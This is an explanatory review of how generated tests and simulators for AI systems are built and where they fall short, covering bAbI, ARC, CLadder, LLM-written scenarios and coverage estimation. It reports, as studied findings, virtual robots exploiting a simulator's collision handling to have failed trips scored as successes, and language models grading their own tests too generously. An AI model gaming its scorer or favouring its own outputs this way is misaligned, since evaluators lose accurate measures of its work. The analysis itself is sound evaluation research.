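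In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) trained models on bAbI without showing them the questions, only the stories. The models were right more than half the time on 14 of the 20 tasks, and on some they did as well as models that also saw the questions. Guessing would give 50% on a yes-or-no task, but where models did as well without the question as with it, the story alone was usually enough to predict the answer.

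Researchers nevertheless kept using bAbI to test new model designs, and accuracy on its story tasks passed 99%. In *Dyna-bAbI*, Tamari, Richardson and colleagues (2021) asked whether the high-scoring models understood the stories. They rebuilt the simulator so that a settings file, rather than a fixed script, controlled each story's contents. They then tested models on combinations of elements that the original tasks had kept separate.

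One of the original tasks requires tracking objects that people carry. Another requires working out who a pronoun refers to, as in "John moved to the park. Then he went to the kitchen." No story in either task requires both skills. In an invented story that combines them, John picks up an apple, "he" goes to the kitchen, and the question is where the apple is. A model that had learned both skills should answer this easily.

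Models that had scored over 99% on the separate tasks did badly on such mixtures. Accuracy fell by 30% to 50% for models first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and by 50% to 80% for those designed for bAbI. Every event, pronoun and type of question in the new stories had appeared in training, and the same simulated world produced the answers. The models therefore failed because they hadn't learned how that world worked, not because the stories contained situations it couldn't express.

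Extra training examples helped mainly when they were varied. For the version with 12 tasks, Tamari and colleagues expanded the original 108,000 training examples to 368,831 by adding questions about the stories. They also generated a separate, more varied set of 24,772 examples, which helped much more despite being a fifteenth of the size. But a model trained on varied examples still scored below 70% on the most complex combinations. It also answered some questions correctly but failed when they were reworded.

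Tamari and colleagues also thought the new tasks were better because the recombined stories ranked a range of models much as SQuAD did, a test based on questions that people wrote about Wikipedia articles. Models that had first learned from ordinary text did far better on SQuAD than models that hadn't, but there was little difference on the original bAbI, where both kinds often scored perfectly.

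### Agents that exploit a simulator's flaws

A system that trains in a simulator may learn to use its flaws as well as its patterns. Habitat, a simulator from Facebook's AI researchers, lets virtual robots practise finding their way through scanned buildings. When a virtual robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the surface, whereas a real robot generally stops.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2020), Kadian, Truong and colleagues found that virtual robots had learned to exploit the simulator's handling of collisions. The robots slid along walls to get through parts of the building that a real robot couldn't cross, and the simulator counted the trip as a success. To see how much this mattered, the researchers scanned a real laboratory, made a virtual copy and ran nine navigation systems in both. With the settings from a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success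 rates was 0.18, so a system's rank in the simulator barely predicted its rank in the laboratory. After the researchers adjusted the simulator, including how it handled collisions, the correlation rose to 0.844.

Both figures are rough because they come from only nine systems. By a standard calculation, the 95% range is about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. The researchers also chose the new settings because those settings improved the match with the same laboratory, so the correlation might be lower in a different building.

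The robots that slid along walls moved in a way that the program scoring them allowed, but no designer believed that robots can travel like this. A program can contain assumptions that its designer never held, and a system under test will learn those as readily as the intended ones. They are also difficult to spot by reading the code, since sliding is a sensible convenience in a game and becomes a flaw only when a system learns to exploit it.

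### Tests that nobody can practise for

François Chollet makes a more general objection to generated tests in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a test has to control for how much practice the system has had. If a program can produce unlimited new items, developers can train a system on enough of them to score well, and the score is little evidence of how the system would handle something unfamiliar. Chollet therefore recommends that intelligence tests avoid tasks for which anyone can generate unlimited data.

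Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is a set of puzzles on small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wrote the puzzles by hand and kept some private, so that neither the systems nor their developers could prepare for them.

Others can still build the missing generator. In *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024), Michael Hodel describes writing one for each of ARC's 400 public training puzzles. Each generator produces new pairs of grids that follow the original puzzle's rule, so a system can train on thousands of examples of that rule instead of a handful. Because the generators add no new rules, this training doesn't expose the private puzzles, but a developer can use it to make a system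 skilled at the public ones.

Hodel also had to decide whether features shared by all of a puzzle's examples, such as a single grid size or always having three objects, were part of the rule, because nothing stated this. Hodel generally removed such limits when the rule didn't seem to need them. Another programmer might have judged some of the 400 puzzles differently, and a system trained on Hodel's examples learns Hodel's reading of each one.

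Chollet's objection is strongest when a test is meant to measure how well a system handles novelty. It is weaker when the test is meant to measure a particular skill, because people also acquire skills through practice, and a pupil who learned subtraction from a million generated problems can still subtract. With CLadder, however, practice can teach a system to compare two numbers instead of the skill being tested, and the score would not show the difference.

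### Simple baselines and withheld generators

Clarke and colleagues suggest that evaluators always compare a language model with a simpler one trained on the same public data. If a random forest reaches 87%, a language model's 85% is no reason to credit it with causal reasoning. The comparison requires few resources and is most useful when made separately for each type of question. On CLadder, it would give an evaluator reason to disregard the collider questions and pay more attention to the fixed-rule counterfactuals.

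A simple baseline can find only the shortcuts it can represent. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers on 19 benchmarks, using mainly the words and pairs of words in each question. They measured success with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Kappa was above 0.2 on nine of the benchmarks. A kappa of 0.2 is equivalent to 60% accuracy on a yes-or-no test with an even split. Clarke and colleagues report that CLadder, one of the 19, was among the least vulnerable. The random forest's 87% would be a kappa of about 0.74. The results probably differ because a classifier of words can detect that "50%" and "70%" appear in a question, but not which is larger.

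Pacchiardi and colleagues also checked whether language models did better on the questions that their classifiers could predict. They found moderate evidence of this for models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer. This doesn't prove that the models used the same cues as the classifiers, because the predictable questions may have been easier.

Designers can remove shortcuts once they know about them. Dai and colleagues discarded many of the questions that a simpler calculation would answer, reducing the share of such questions from 57.9% to 37.9%. For questions about direct and indirect effects, the share stayed near 90%, because randomly built graphs rarely contain the structure that makes the full calculation necessary. Designers can also use matched sets. For example, two stories could have the same overall recovery rates, 50% with the drug and 70% without, but differ in whether severity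 influenced who took it. Comparing the rates would then give the right answer for only one of the stories.

Clarke and colleagues also propose keeping both the generator and its output private, as the organisers of some competitions in causal inference have done. A system can't learn a generator's patterns if it is never exposed to them. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from reading the code to find out what the designer left out or got wrong. Dai and colleagues found the faulty items in CLadder because anyone can download them. Privacy is also hard to maintain when the models run on a company's servers, because every evaluation sends the company new questions.

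## Do scenarios written by language models remove the limit?

A designer who writes templates can include only the situations that occur to them. A language model is trained on far more text than any designer could read, including many accounts of people losing things, misunderstanding each other and changing their minds. If someone asked it how Maya might find out where her scissors went, it could suggest a text from Tom, a rattle from the basket or an overheard phone call, and write a story about each without anyone having to list the variables first. The hope is that one designer's assumptions about the world would no longer limit what such a test can show.

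### What a model could write and what it tends to write

Given an open-ended prompt, a language model writes the same few kinds of story again and again, though it could write almost any story with a suitable prompt. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used prompts such as "Tell me a story" to collect 5,000 stories from each of four small models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained the word "lighthouse", 26.5% had a character called Elias, and 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, most of them names and occupations.

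The models' stories didn't match the balance of their training data. "Elias" was about 900 times as common in the stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. The Allen Institute publishes the training data for its model, OLMo 3, so Hamilton and Mimno could search that too. Under 4% of the stories used in the later stages of its training contained any of the 11 words. The breadth of a model's training data therefore doesn't determine what it writes, although that breadth was the reason to trust it to write scenarios. A test designer would use more specific prompts than these unusually open ones, but the researchers report similar behaviour with more complex prompts.

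*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each of which set up a situation, and compared the stories people had posted in response with stories ten models wrote for the same prompts. Each story was compared with two others to see which had the more similar plot, mainly using an automatic method that agreed with human judges 82% of the time. When the starting story came from a model, the method picked a person's story over a model's only 9% to 17% of the time. When the starting story came from a person, the method picked another person's story over a model's 30.8% of the time. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their word choices more random, added little variety.

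The last figure means that people's stories were usually closer to a model's than to each other. Thennal and Hatzel suggest that the leading models converge on an average story, which would explain this. If people's stories scatter around an average with variance σ², the expected squared distance between two people's stories is 2σ², but the expected squared distance from a person's story to the average one is only σ². A model that always wrote the average story would therefore resemble each person more than people resemble each other, but it would have no variety, and someone who checked its scenarios one at a time would not notice.

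In the earlier bound, a language model's coverage is close to 1, because it can write almost any situation given the right prompt. Its frequencies can still be far from real ones. Suppose 60% of everyday situations are of kinds that it practically never writes unless told to. Then *d*, the distance between its frequencies and the real ones, is at least 0.6. If a system scores 0.95 and the key differs from people on 5% of items, its agreement with people could be as low as 0.95 − 0.05 − 0.60 = 0.30. This frequency gap lowers the limit about as much as the coverage gap did in the earlier worked example, where the generator couldn't express 60% of situations at all and the lower limit was 0.32.

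This is still progress, because a frequency gap is easier to close, although the designer must first notice it. If nobody in the stories ever makes a phone call, the designer can ask the model to include phone calls in one sentence, whereas a template generator would need a new variable and a new rule.

### Who still makes the choices

Researchers delegate different amounts of the work to language models. For BigToM, GPT-4 only filled slots in a causal diagram. A model could also write the templates, which would raise the limit of about 180 distinct items that the Graz review reported for most generators. Someone would still have to decide what the templates should test and how to score the answers.

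In *GroundAct*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models write small text-based worlds, tasks and the conditions for success. In one example, an agent has to clear a workbench that holds a mug, a coffee stain and a 50 kg cable spool. The agent isn't told that the stain needs a cloth or that the spool is too heavy to move alone. The researchers themselves chose the seven kinds of task, set weight limits for agents, and required agents to hold a suitable tool when cleaning. Of 2,100 candidate scenarios, 1,500 passed the checks. Laboratories were the setting for 39% of these and offices for 19%. That mix presumably came from the researchers' starting texts and the model's own tendencies. It does no harm in a test of planning, but it doesn't reflect where most people spend their time.

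In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared models as test designers by having them write both questions and answers. The topics came from four existing tests, including one on theory of mind.

A model can also play the people in a scenario. In SOTOPIA, which Xuhui Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, two characters with private goals hold a conversation, for instance to agree on a price, and the system under test plays one of them. No script limits what either can say, but the researchers chose the seven scoring criteria, which include reaching the goal, keeping secrets and preserving the relationship. Concordia, a software library that Google DeepMind released the same year, adds a "game master", as in a tabletop role-playing game. Characters say what they want to do, and the game master, typically a language model, decides whether it works and what happens next. If Maya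 opens the drawer, the game master decides whether she finds the scissors, as a physics engine does in other tests.

| Test | What language models supply | Who sets the categories | Who filters | How answers are scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | sentences for a fixed diagram | researchers | researchers, on a sample | rule from the diagram |
| GroundAct | scenes, tasks, success conditions | researchers | programs and human annotators | program checks the final state |
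| BenchBench | questions and answers | earlier tests, plus researchers' quotas | programs and models | match with the designer's answer, or a model's marks |
| SOTOPIA | scenarios, characters, dialogue | researchers | researchers | usually GPT-4's marks on seven dimensions |

### Can models check what models write?

Zheng and colleagues summarised each of the four existing tests in a "domain card", a list of its topics and typical terms. Six models then wrote questions from the cards, with quotas for topic, format, difficulty and the share of deliberately tricky items, and ten models answered them. Of 16,669 questions, 14,893 passed the checks for faults such as ambiguity or a wrong answer. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had the lowest rejection rate, at 3.5%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next had the highest, at 14.1%. Models' skill at answering questions correlated only moderately with their skill at writing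 them, at about 0.37.

The cards leave out whatever the earlier tests left out, as the researchers acknowledge. Their main measure of quality also depends on the models. A question counts as good if models that do well on the other questions tend to get it right and weaker models tend to get it wrong. If the strongest models all misread a person's motives in the same way, a question that exposed this would score badly, and the filter might reject it as having a wrong answer.

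It can be hard to tell a difficult question from a faulty one. On the theory-of-mind questions in Chinese, the strongest models' accuracy was 62 points lower on Qwen3-Next's tricky items than on its ordinary ones. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign of effective design, but it could also mean that many of the answers marked correct were wrong or arguable. Only having people answer the same questions could settle this. Two people checked 146 questions from across the collection and found serious flaws in five. But their ratings of ambiguity agreed less than chance would predict, perhaps because they used the rating scale differently.

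Another check is to change the model that writes the scenarios and see whether the results change. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, tested how well 49 models comfort people in distress. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 30 scenarios for each of four topics, including loneliness, and GPT-5.4 wrote 30 for each of the other three, including grief. The researchers wrote the nine scoring dimensions by hand and used the same ones throughout. They report that each family of models had the same pattern of strengths whichever model wrote the scenarios.

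This is weaker evidence than it seems. The writer and the topic changed together, so a difference between writers could have cancelled out a difference between topics. Having both models write about grief would have been a cleaner test. The stable pattern might also come from the scoring dimensions, which never changed.

The instructions and the filter were the same for both writers, and probably mattered more than the choice of writer. One of the nine dimensions, advice restraint, rewards a model for not rushing to solve the person's problem. The instructions asked for opening messages that didn't say what kind of support the person wanted, and the filter rejected scenarios that steered the listener towards a particular piece of advice. A message like "My landlord is evicting me on Friday, what do I do?" would therefore rarely appear. A system that never gave practical advice could do very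 well on this dimension, and switching the writer from Claude to GPT-5.4 wouldn't reveal the problem.

Huang and colleagues later let Claude Sonnet 4.6 propose its own scoring dimensions and used a formula to choose which to keep. The formula multiplied four numbers between 0 and 1: how much the models' scores differed, how stable the scores were, whether the differences held up on a topic set aside for checking, and how little the dimensions overlapped. Over 11 rounds, four new dimensions passed, including one for how well a model repairs a misunderstanding. Claude proposed a dimension for expressing uncertainty five times, and it failed each time. The researchers' formula still determined which ideas counted as good, and none of its four numbers measures what a distressed person would find helpful.

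*Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models* (Doleh, Somers and Chinnam, 2026) applied standards from psychological testing to 4,238 model-written scenarios about business decisions. The researchers fixed four domains, three levels of complexity and a formula for scoring complexity. Average scores rose as intended, from 16.5 for simple scenarios to 30.0 for moderate and 43.5 for complex ones. Five models from different companies also rated complexity, and their agreement on the 44 scenarios that all five rated was 0.997 out of 1.

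However, the complexity score had a correlation of 0.91 with the number of words in the scenario, and 0.86 after controlling for the intended level, so five judges who responded mainly to length could have agreed almost as well. The pipeline also discarded some scenarios that scored too low or missed their intended level, which accounts for a little of the separation between levels. The researchers say that agreement between models shows consistency, not correctness, and they had no data on how hard people find these decisions.

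### When one family of models writes, answers and grades

A model may do well on a test it wrote because the test suits it. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write questions in mathematics and in general language understanding, then measured each model's accuracy relative to the group's average. On average, a model's relative accuracy was higher on its own questions than on human-made tests, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

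The researchers looked for three sources of this advantage. A model might write about topics it knows well, phrase questions in a familiar style, or put wrong answers in the key and then repeat the same mistakes when it takes the test. They measured each separately, for example by having a model write the answers to questions from people. Wrong answers accounted for 67% of the combined effect in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. (For some steps, OpenAI's o3-mini stood in for human annotators.)

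Wrong answers in a test's key can make a better model score lower than the model that wrote the test. In an invented example, a model writes a yes-or-no test and gets 80% of the answers in the key right. When it takes the test, it gives the same answers and scores 100%. A better model, which is right 90% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes, matches the key on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of questions. Someone would eventually find such errors in a mathematics test by working through the problems, but they could go unnoticed for much longer in questions about why a neighbour hadn't returned a ladder.

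The advantage grows if the model also does the grading. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied translation into English from four languages with relatively little training data, including Bemba and Aymara. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in these languages, and all three translated them. When each model graded the translations of its own texts, it ranked itself first.

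| Model | Own advantage when it only writes the texts | Own advantage when it writes and grades |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

The figures show how many places higher a model ranked among the three on its own test than on the other two models' tests. The researchers prompted each model to vary its topics, lengths and styles, but its texts still resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. In widely used languages, the translations were so good that the researchers couldn't measure the bias reliably. Everyday stories in English might therefore show less of it, though a model can favour itself more when an answer is a matter of opinion.

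Not every model favours itself. *Play Favorites* (2025), which allowed for the quality of written answers, found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded their own answers too generously, while Llama 3 8B graded its own too harshly. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. In the computer science part of BenchBench, GPT models did 2.6 points better on questions from their own family than on others, but Claude models did 9.1 points worse. Zheng and colleagues point out that a family may simply write harder questions. Their filter also removed many questions with wrong answers, and such questions were the main source of the advantage that Yuan and colleagues found.

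The test of emotional support shows the circularity most clearly, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than half of the scenarios, graded the conversations and was one of the models under test. It scored itself 1.42 points higher than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a ten-point scale of advice restraint. When Huang and colleagues had other models grade the same conversations, the improvement was 1.00 points with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 0.38 with GLM-5. Some of the improvement seems real, but its size depends heavily on the grader.

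Using several model families helps. Yuan and colleagues had different models reword each other's questions and compare answers, then combined their tests. This raised the average correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833. But mixing models cancels out only the mistakes and habits they don't share, and the lighthouses appeared in stories from all four companies' models. If models from many families write, answer and grade a test with no human answers in it, a high score shows agreement with how language models generally represent the world. That may be close to what people think, but the test can't measure how close.

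### Environments written as code

The most ambitious generators have a language model write the program itself. OMNI-EPIC, which Maxence Faldor and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates training tasks for virtual robots. The system first describes a new task, such as crossing a moving bridge, and then writes the code for the environment and for judging success. It could in principle produce any task in any world that a computer can simulate, because a program can describe any such world.

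Most possible programs would be useless, so OMNI-EPIC keeps only tasks that are learnable and interesting. A task is learnable if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the robot at that stage. A language model judges whether it is interesting by comparing it with similar tasks already in the archive. Both filters make sense for training, but they would distort a test of everyday knowledge, because ordinary life consists largely of routine tasks. Putting scissors back in a drawer, for example, is neither challenging nor novel, and once the archive contained one such task, the language model would tend to reject the next.

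Being able to express any computable task also doesn't help anyone choose the right one. Some program may predict exactly what Maya's colleagues would say about her trip to the drawer, but nobody knows which one, and any candidate a language model wrote would depend on the model's assumptions about how colleagues think. In practice, the program is also limited by its tools. OMNI-EPIC's environments run in PyBullet, a physics engine that robotics researchers use mainly for solid bodies and joints, so someone would have to write new physics code for a task about dissolving sugar.

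### Whose model is it now?

Language models reduce the limit most for the contents of a scenario, because they can supply settings, events and turns of conversation that no designer would have listed. They reduce it much less for the categories, filters and scoring, which researchers still chose in most of these tests or took from earlier ones. When a model writes the answers or gives the marks, a limit remains, because the model's assumptions about the domain replace the designer's.

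The assumptions behind the scenarios now come from several sources, and one of them, the language model, is hard to inspect. Anyone can read the toy generator's code to see how often Maya leaves the room, but there is nowhere to look up how often a language model will write about a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno had to generate 20,000 stories and count, and they still couldn't fully explain the result. The companies that train these models probably didn't choose such frequencies deliberately. When a company replaces a model with a newer version, the mix of scenarios may change even if the evaluator's prompt stays the same.

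## How can one find what a generator leaves out, and fill it?

Software testers and game designers have more systematic methods than counting lighthouses for finding out what a program tends to produce. These methods are good at finding situations that a generator could produce but rarely does. To find situations it can't produce at all, an evaluator needs evidence from outside the program.

### Measures from inside the generator

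Combinatorial coverage comes from software testing. A tester lists a program's inputs and the values each can take, then checks how many combinations of values the tests include. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) formally defines combinatorial coverage as |*D*| ÷ |*U*|, where *U* is the set of all valid combinations of values for any *t* variables and *D* is the set of those combinations that appear in a collection of items.

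With *t* = 2, a combination in the toy generator is a pair such as "scissors" and "leaves". Its six variables allow 30,570 valid pairs, and each story contains 15 of them. Including every pair would take at least 5,000 stories, but far fewer than 764 million. The minimum is 5,000 because each story contains only one of the 5,000 possible pairs of a first person and an object. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites evidence that testing two- to four-way combinations can find more than 90% of failures in ordinary software, though such tests can miss faults that depend on a larger combination.

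None of the 30,570 pairs includes a phone call. The designer's list of variables determines *U*, so coverage can reach 100% whatever the list omits. An experiment by Cody and colleagues shows how much one variable can matter. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones. Its accuracy fell from 99% on upright digits to 44% at 45 degrees and 17% at 90 degrees. They described each image by four variables: the digit, whether it had a closed loop, how dense the ink was, and where the image fell on a map drawn by a second neural network. As the rotation increased, the share of pairs from the upright images that were missing from the rotated ones rose from 0 to 28%, and this share correlated with the error rate. Without the map variable, this correlation disappeared, because rotating a digit hardly changes its loops or ink density.

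Game designers use a different method, expressive range analysis, which Gillian Smith and Jim Whitehead introduced in 2010 for programs that generate game levels. The designer generates a large set of levels, takes two measurements of each, and plots the results on a heatmap (Withington and Tokarchuk, 2023, *The Right Variety*). Common choices are linearity (how flat a level is) and leniency (how easy it is). Dense areas show what the program tends to make, and empty areas show what it rarely or never makes. If the toy stories were plotted by the number of people and the number of times the object moves, all 764 million would fall on the same point.

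Unlike combinatorial coverage, this method can place human-made material on the same plot. Withington and Tokarchuk used a collection with 15 levels from the original Super Mario Bros. and 9,000 generated ones. If people's stories filled an area that a generator's stories left empty, the designer would have found a gap. But someone has to choose the right measurements, because levels that vary greatly on two measurements can all be alike on a third. If nobody thinks to measure how characters find things out, the plot won't show that they only do so by watching. *Exploring Minecraft Settlement Generators with Generative Shift Analysis* (2023) likewise concludes that the method's usefulness depends mostly on how relevant the measurements are.

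Using a language model to measure variety doesn't avoid this choice. *On the Evaluation of Generative Robotic Simulations* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared three programs that generate tasks for robots. RoboGen did better on how much the task descriptions differed in meaning, but GenSim and BBSEA did better on how hard the robots' movements were to predict. The first measure also depends heavily on which language model turns the descriptions into numbers.

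### Sampling situations from everyday life

To find a missing variable, an evaluator needs a record of situations that the designer didn't choose. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) describes one that the psychologist Egon Brunswik collected in the 1940s. For four weeks, an experimenter periodically followed a student through her day, stopped her at random moments, and asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at. Her daily routine determined what was in the 180 situations this produced.

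An evaluator could check the toy generator in a similar way. A phone app could ask people at random times to describe the last occasion when they wondered what somebody else knew, or coders could watch randomly chosen minutes of household video. Coders would then record whether the generator could express each situation. If it could express 270 out of 600, its estimated coverage would be 45%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The evaluator wouldn't need to weight situations by how common they are, because common ones would turn up more often in the sample.

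Suppose the designer then adds variables until the generator can express all 600 situations. Its coverage still won't be 100%, because later samples will contain new types of situation. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited largely to Alan Turing, predicts how common these will be. It is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of situations. If 90 of the 600 situations belong to types that appeared only once, then

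share of future situations of unseen types ≈ 90 ÷ 600 = 15%.

To see why, suppose we set aside each situation in turn and check whether its type appears among the other 599. For 90 of the 600 it doesn't, so the 601st situation should be of a new type about 15% of the time. The extended generator would therefore cover about 85% of everyday situations. If another 40 types appeared exactly twice, the margin of error under a standard formula would be about 4 percentage points. The estimate assumes that the situations are drawn independently from the population of interest, so 600 situations from one household would be of little use for estimating coverage in other homes. It also doesn't identify the unseen types.

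The estimate depends on what counts as a type. Coders might treat hearing by phone, by text and from a neighbour as three types, each seen once, or combine them as "being told". With the same diaries, broader categories could cut the 90 single cases to 30 and the estimate to 5%. If coders treated every situation as unique, the estimate would be 100%. So the coding scheme is also somebody's model of the domain. A coder who believes that people learn things only by seeing them or being told will probably code a half-overheard phone call as "told".

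Evaluators can reduce this dependence by having several people develop coding schemes independently and reporting the estimate under each. They can also compare the coders' lists of missing variables to estimate the total number missing, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one coder lists 20 missing variables, another lists 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second coder found half of the first coder's variables, so probably found about half of all the missing variables. That suggests a total of about 50, of which the two coders have found 35. However, coders with similar backgrounds tend to notice the same things, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

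Collecting open descriptions also helps, as when Mao and colleagues had people complete sentences about CLEVRER videos. Several coders can sort the same free text in different ways, and sort it again if someone later thinks of a new variable, whereas a diary with boxes to tick records only the distinctions its author had in mind. People writing free text still leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, so video is a useful check.

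### Comparing independently built generators

Evaluators can also look for omissions by comparing generators that different teams built to test the same ability. They train a copy of the same model on each generator's items, then test every copy on all the generators. The figures in this matrix are invented.

| Training items | Score on A | Score on B | Score on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 50% | 60% |
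| From A | 95% | 52% | 62% |
| From B | 85% | 94% | 63% |
| From C | 57% | 53% | 93% |

The high scores on the diagonal show little, because each copy may have learned its own generator's shortcuts. Training on B raises the score on A by 30 points, but training on A raises the score on B by only 2, so B probably tests most of what A tests, and more. C has almost nothing in common with either. It might include a variable that A and B lack, use a different rule for its answer key, or have unfamiliar wording. To find out, the evaluator would have people answer the C items that the copies trained on A and B got wrong. If people agreed with C's key, the evaluator would next look for a variable missing from A and B. If they didn't, the problem would more likely be C's key.

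Agreement between generators is harder to interpret than disagreement. A model trained on one set of moved-object stories might do well on another because both sets leave out the same things. The comparison is most informative when the teams started from different theories or records of everyday life. Dai and colleagues reported that training on CLadder raised a model's CLadder score and lowered its scores on other causal tests, which amounts to one row of such a matrix.

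If evaluators can't train the systems, they can check whether two tests rank them in the same order. In *PhysicsMind*, Mak, Zhu and colleagues (2026) filmed simple tabletop experiments, built matching simulations, and asked nine models about the centre of mass in both versions. GPT-5 scored 70% on the filmed scenes and 35% on the simulated ones, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 25% and 37.5%. Across all nine, the published scores on the two versions correlate at only about 0.2, or 0.3 using a different DeepSeek-R1 figure given elsewhere in the paper. These correlations are rough, because the scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests about 40 questions per version. Still, a designer could not safely assume that the simulated scenes measure the same thing as the filmed ones.

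### Asking the public what matters

To fill a generator's gaps, evaluators can get material from people other than its designer. For BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated test for household robots, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took 540 activities from time-use surveys, which record how people spend their days, and added others from the titles of more than 180,000 how-to articles. After they removed unsuitable activities, 2,090 remained. They asked 1,461 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 10, how much they wanted a robot to do each one. The final 1,000 activities are the 909 rated highest and 91 from an earlier version of the test.

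This narrowed the coverage gap considerably. By Li and colleagues' count, an earlier simulator, Habitat 2.0, could support only 23% of the 1,000 activities, largely because many involve liquids, cloth or heat. This percentage is close to a direct measurement of coverage, except that every activity counts equally, no matter how often people do it.

But the researchers removed many activities before anyone rated them, because their simulator or notation couldn't express them. They excluded anything that involves other people (their example is asking for a raise) or live animals, takes more than a day, or depends on senses other than sight. They also excluded reading a book. Habitat therefore probably covers well below 23% of everyday life, and a designer who applied the same filter to a test of folk psychology would have almost nothing left. The earlier version, *BEHAVIOR* (2021), reports a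 realistic distribution of activities, but it compares them with only those activities in the American Time Use Survey that could be simulated.

The ratings don't narrow the frequency gap. People rated chores such as scrubbing the bathroom floor high and playing games low, regardless of how much of their time each takes up. The designers could have weighted activities using the time-use surveys, but they would also have needed a record of how often people do the activities from the how-to articles.

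### Sampling situations as well as people

Brunswik's own remedy was representative design, in which experimenters sample everyday situations as carefully as they sample participants. Standard experiments combine every value of one variable with every value of another, equally often. Brunswik objected that this creates combinations that never occur and breaks the natural links between variables. The Moral Machine's designers similarly combined victims' characteristics at random. *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) states the general requirement that both participants and situations should represent the populations researchers want to draw conclusions about.

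For a test of everyday understanding, this would mean turning the 600 diary situations into test items. That would narrow the frequency gap directly, and would narrow the coverage gap except for the roughly 15% of situations that belong to unseen types. Each item would still need an answer. Brunswik's experimenter could measure the object the student had looked at, but finding out why someone opened a drawer requires asking them or an onlooker.

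The method also gives up matched sets. If the people who miss an event in real life are usually also busy or far away, an evaluator can't easily tell which of these facts made an item difficult for a system. Brunswik proposed separating such variables afterwards by statistical analysis, which requires many more items than a matched pair does.

It isn't clear how much difference representative sampling makes to results. Hoffrage and Hertwig, in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*, describe a study of livestock experts who judged pigs for breeding. The experts seemed to use nine to eleven features when they judged invented descriptions that combined 11 features artificially, but fewer than three when they judged photographs of real pigs. The real difference may be smaller, because eight photographs were too few to detect the influence of many features. Representative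 cases changed the results in some other studies of how people make judgments, but not in all of them.

An evaluator who samples situations no longer has to list them, but still has to decide whose situations to sample. Hoffrage and Hertwig call this the problem of defining the reference class and regard it as a key difficulty for the method. The situations of a student in 1940s Berkeley don't represent those of a farmer or a five-year-old today.

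### Games that other people designed

In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose testing AI systems on games that people have designed for one another. They argue that games are miniature versions of real activities and together use nearly every human skill. They collected 7,500 games from Apple's App Store charts in 15 countries and 500 independent games from the Steam store, then chose 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a simplified version of each, and the researchers played these and asked for corrections. People who compared clips of the new versions with clips of the originals rated the similarity of their mechanics at 85.6 out of 100 on average, compared with 16.8 for unrelated games.

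This narrows the coverage gap because many developers contributed ideas, often without knowing of each other. But the selection was strict. Each original needed at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether it was playable within a few minutes, easy to score, possible to write in JavaScript, and free of specialist knowledge. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the 100 games, mostly casual ones, cover only a limited part of the games people could invent. Even a complete collection would favour what is fun over everyday tasks such as putting scissors back in a drawer. A game's popularity also doesn't show how often the situations in it occur in life.

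Each game's scoring rule serves as the answer key, and scores from 106 people provide the human comparison. These scores can support claims about human-level performance, but they don't show whether a system played as people do. The best of seven models, all from 2025, reached 8.5% of the median human score. That figure is a geometric mean, which a few very low scores can pull down sharply. A model that reached 30% of the human score on 65 games and 1% on the other 35 would average about 9%. The models made almost no progress on 30–40% of the games, so the average reflects near-total failure on those games as well as weak play on the rest.

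### Real recordings

One can film what happens in a scene instead of computing it with a physics engine. In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 scenarios involving solids, fluids, light, heat and magnetism for the Physics-IQ benchmark. They filmed each scenario twice from three angles. A video model receives the first three seconds, or just the last frame of those seconds, and generates the next five. The two takes differ slightly even with the same set-up, and a model scores 100% if its video is as close to the first take as the second take is.

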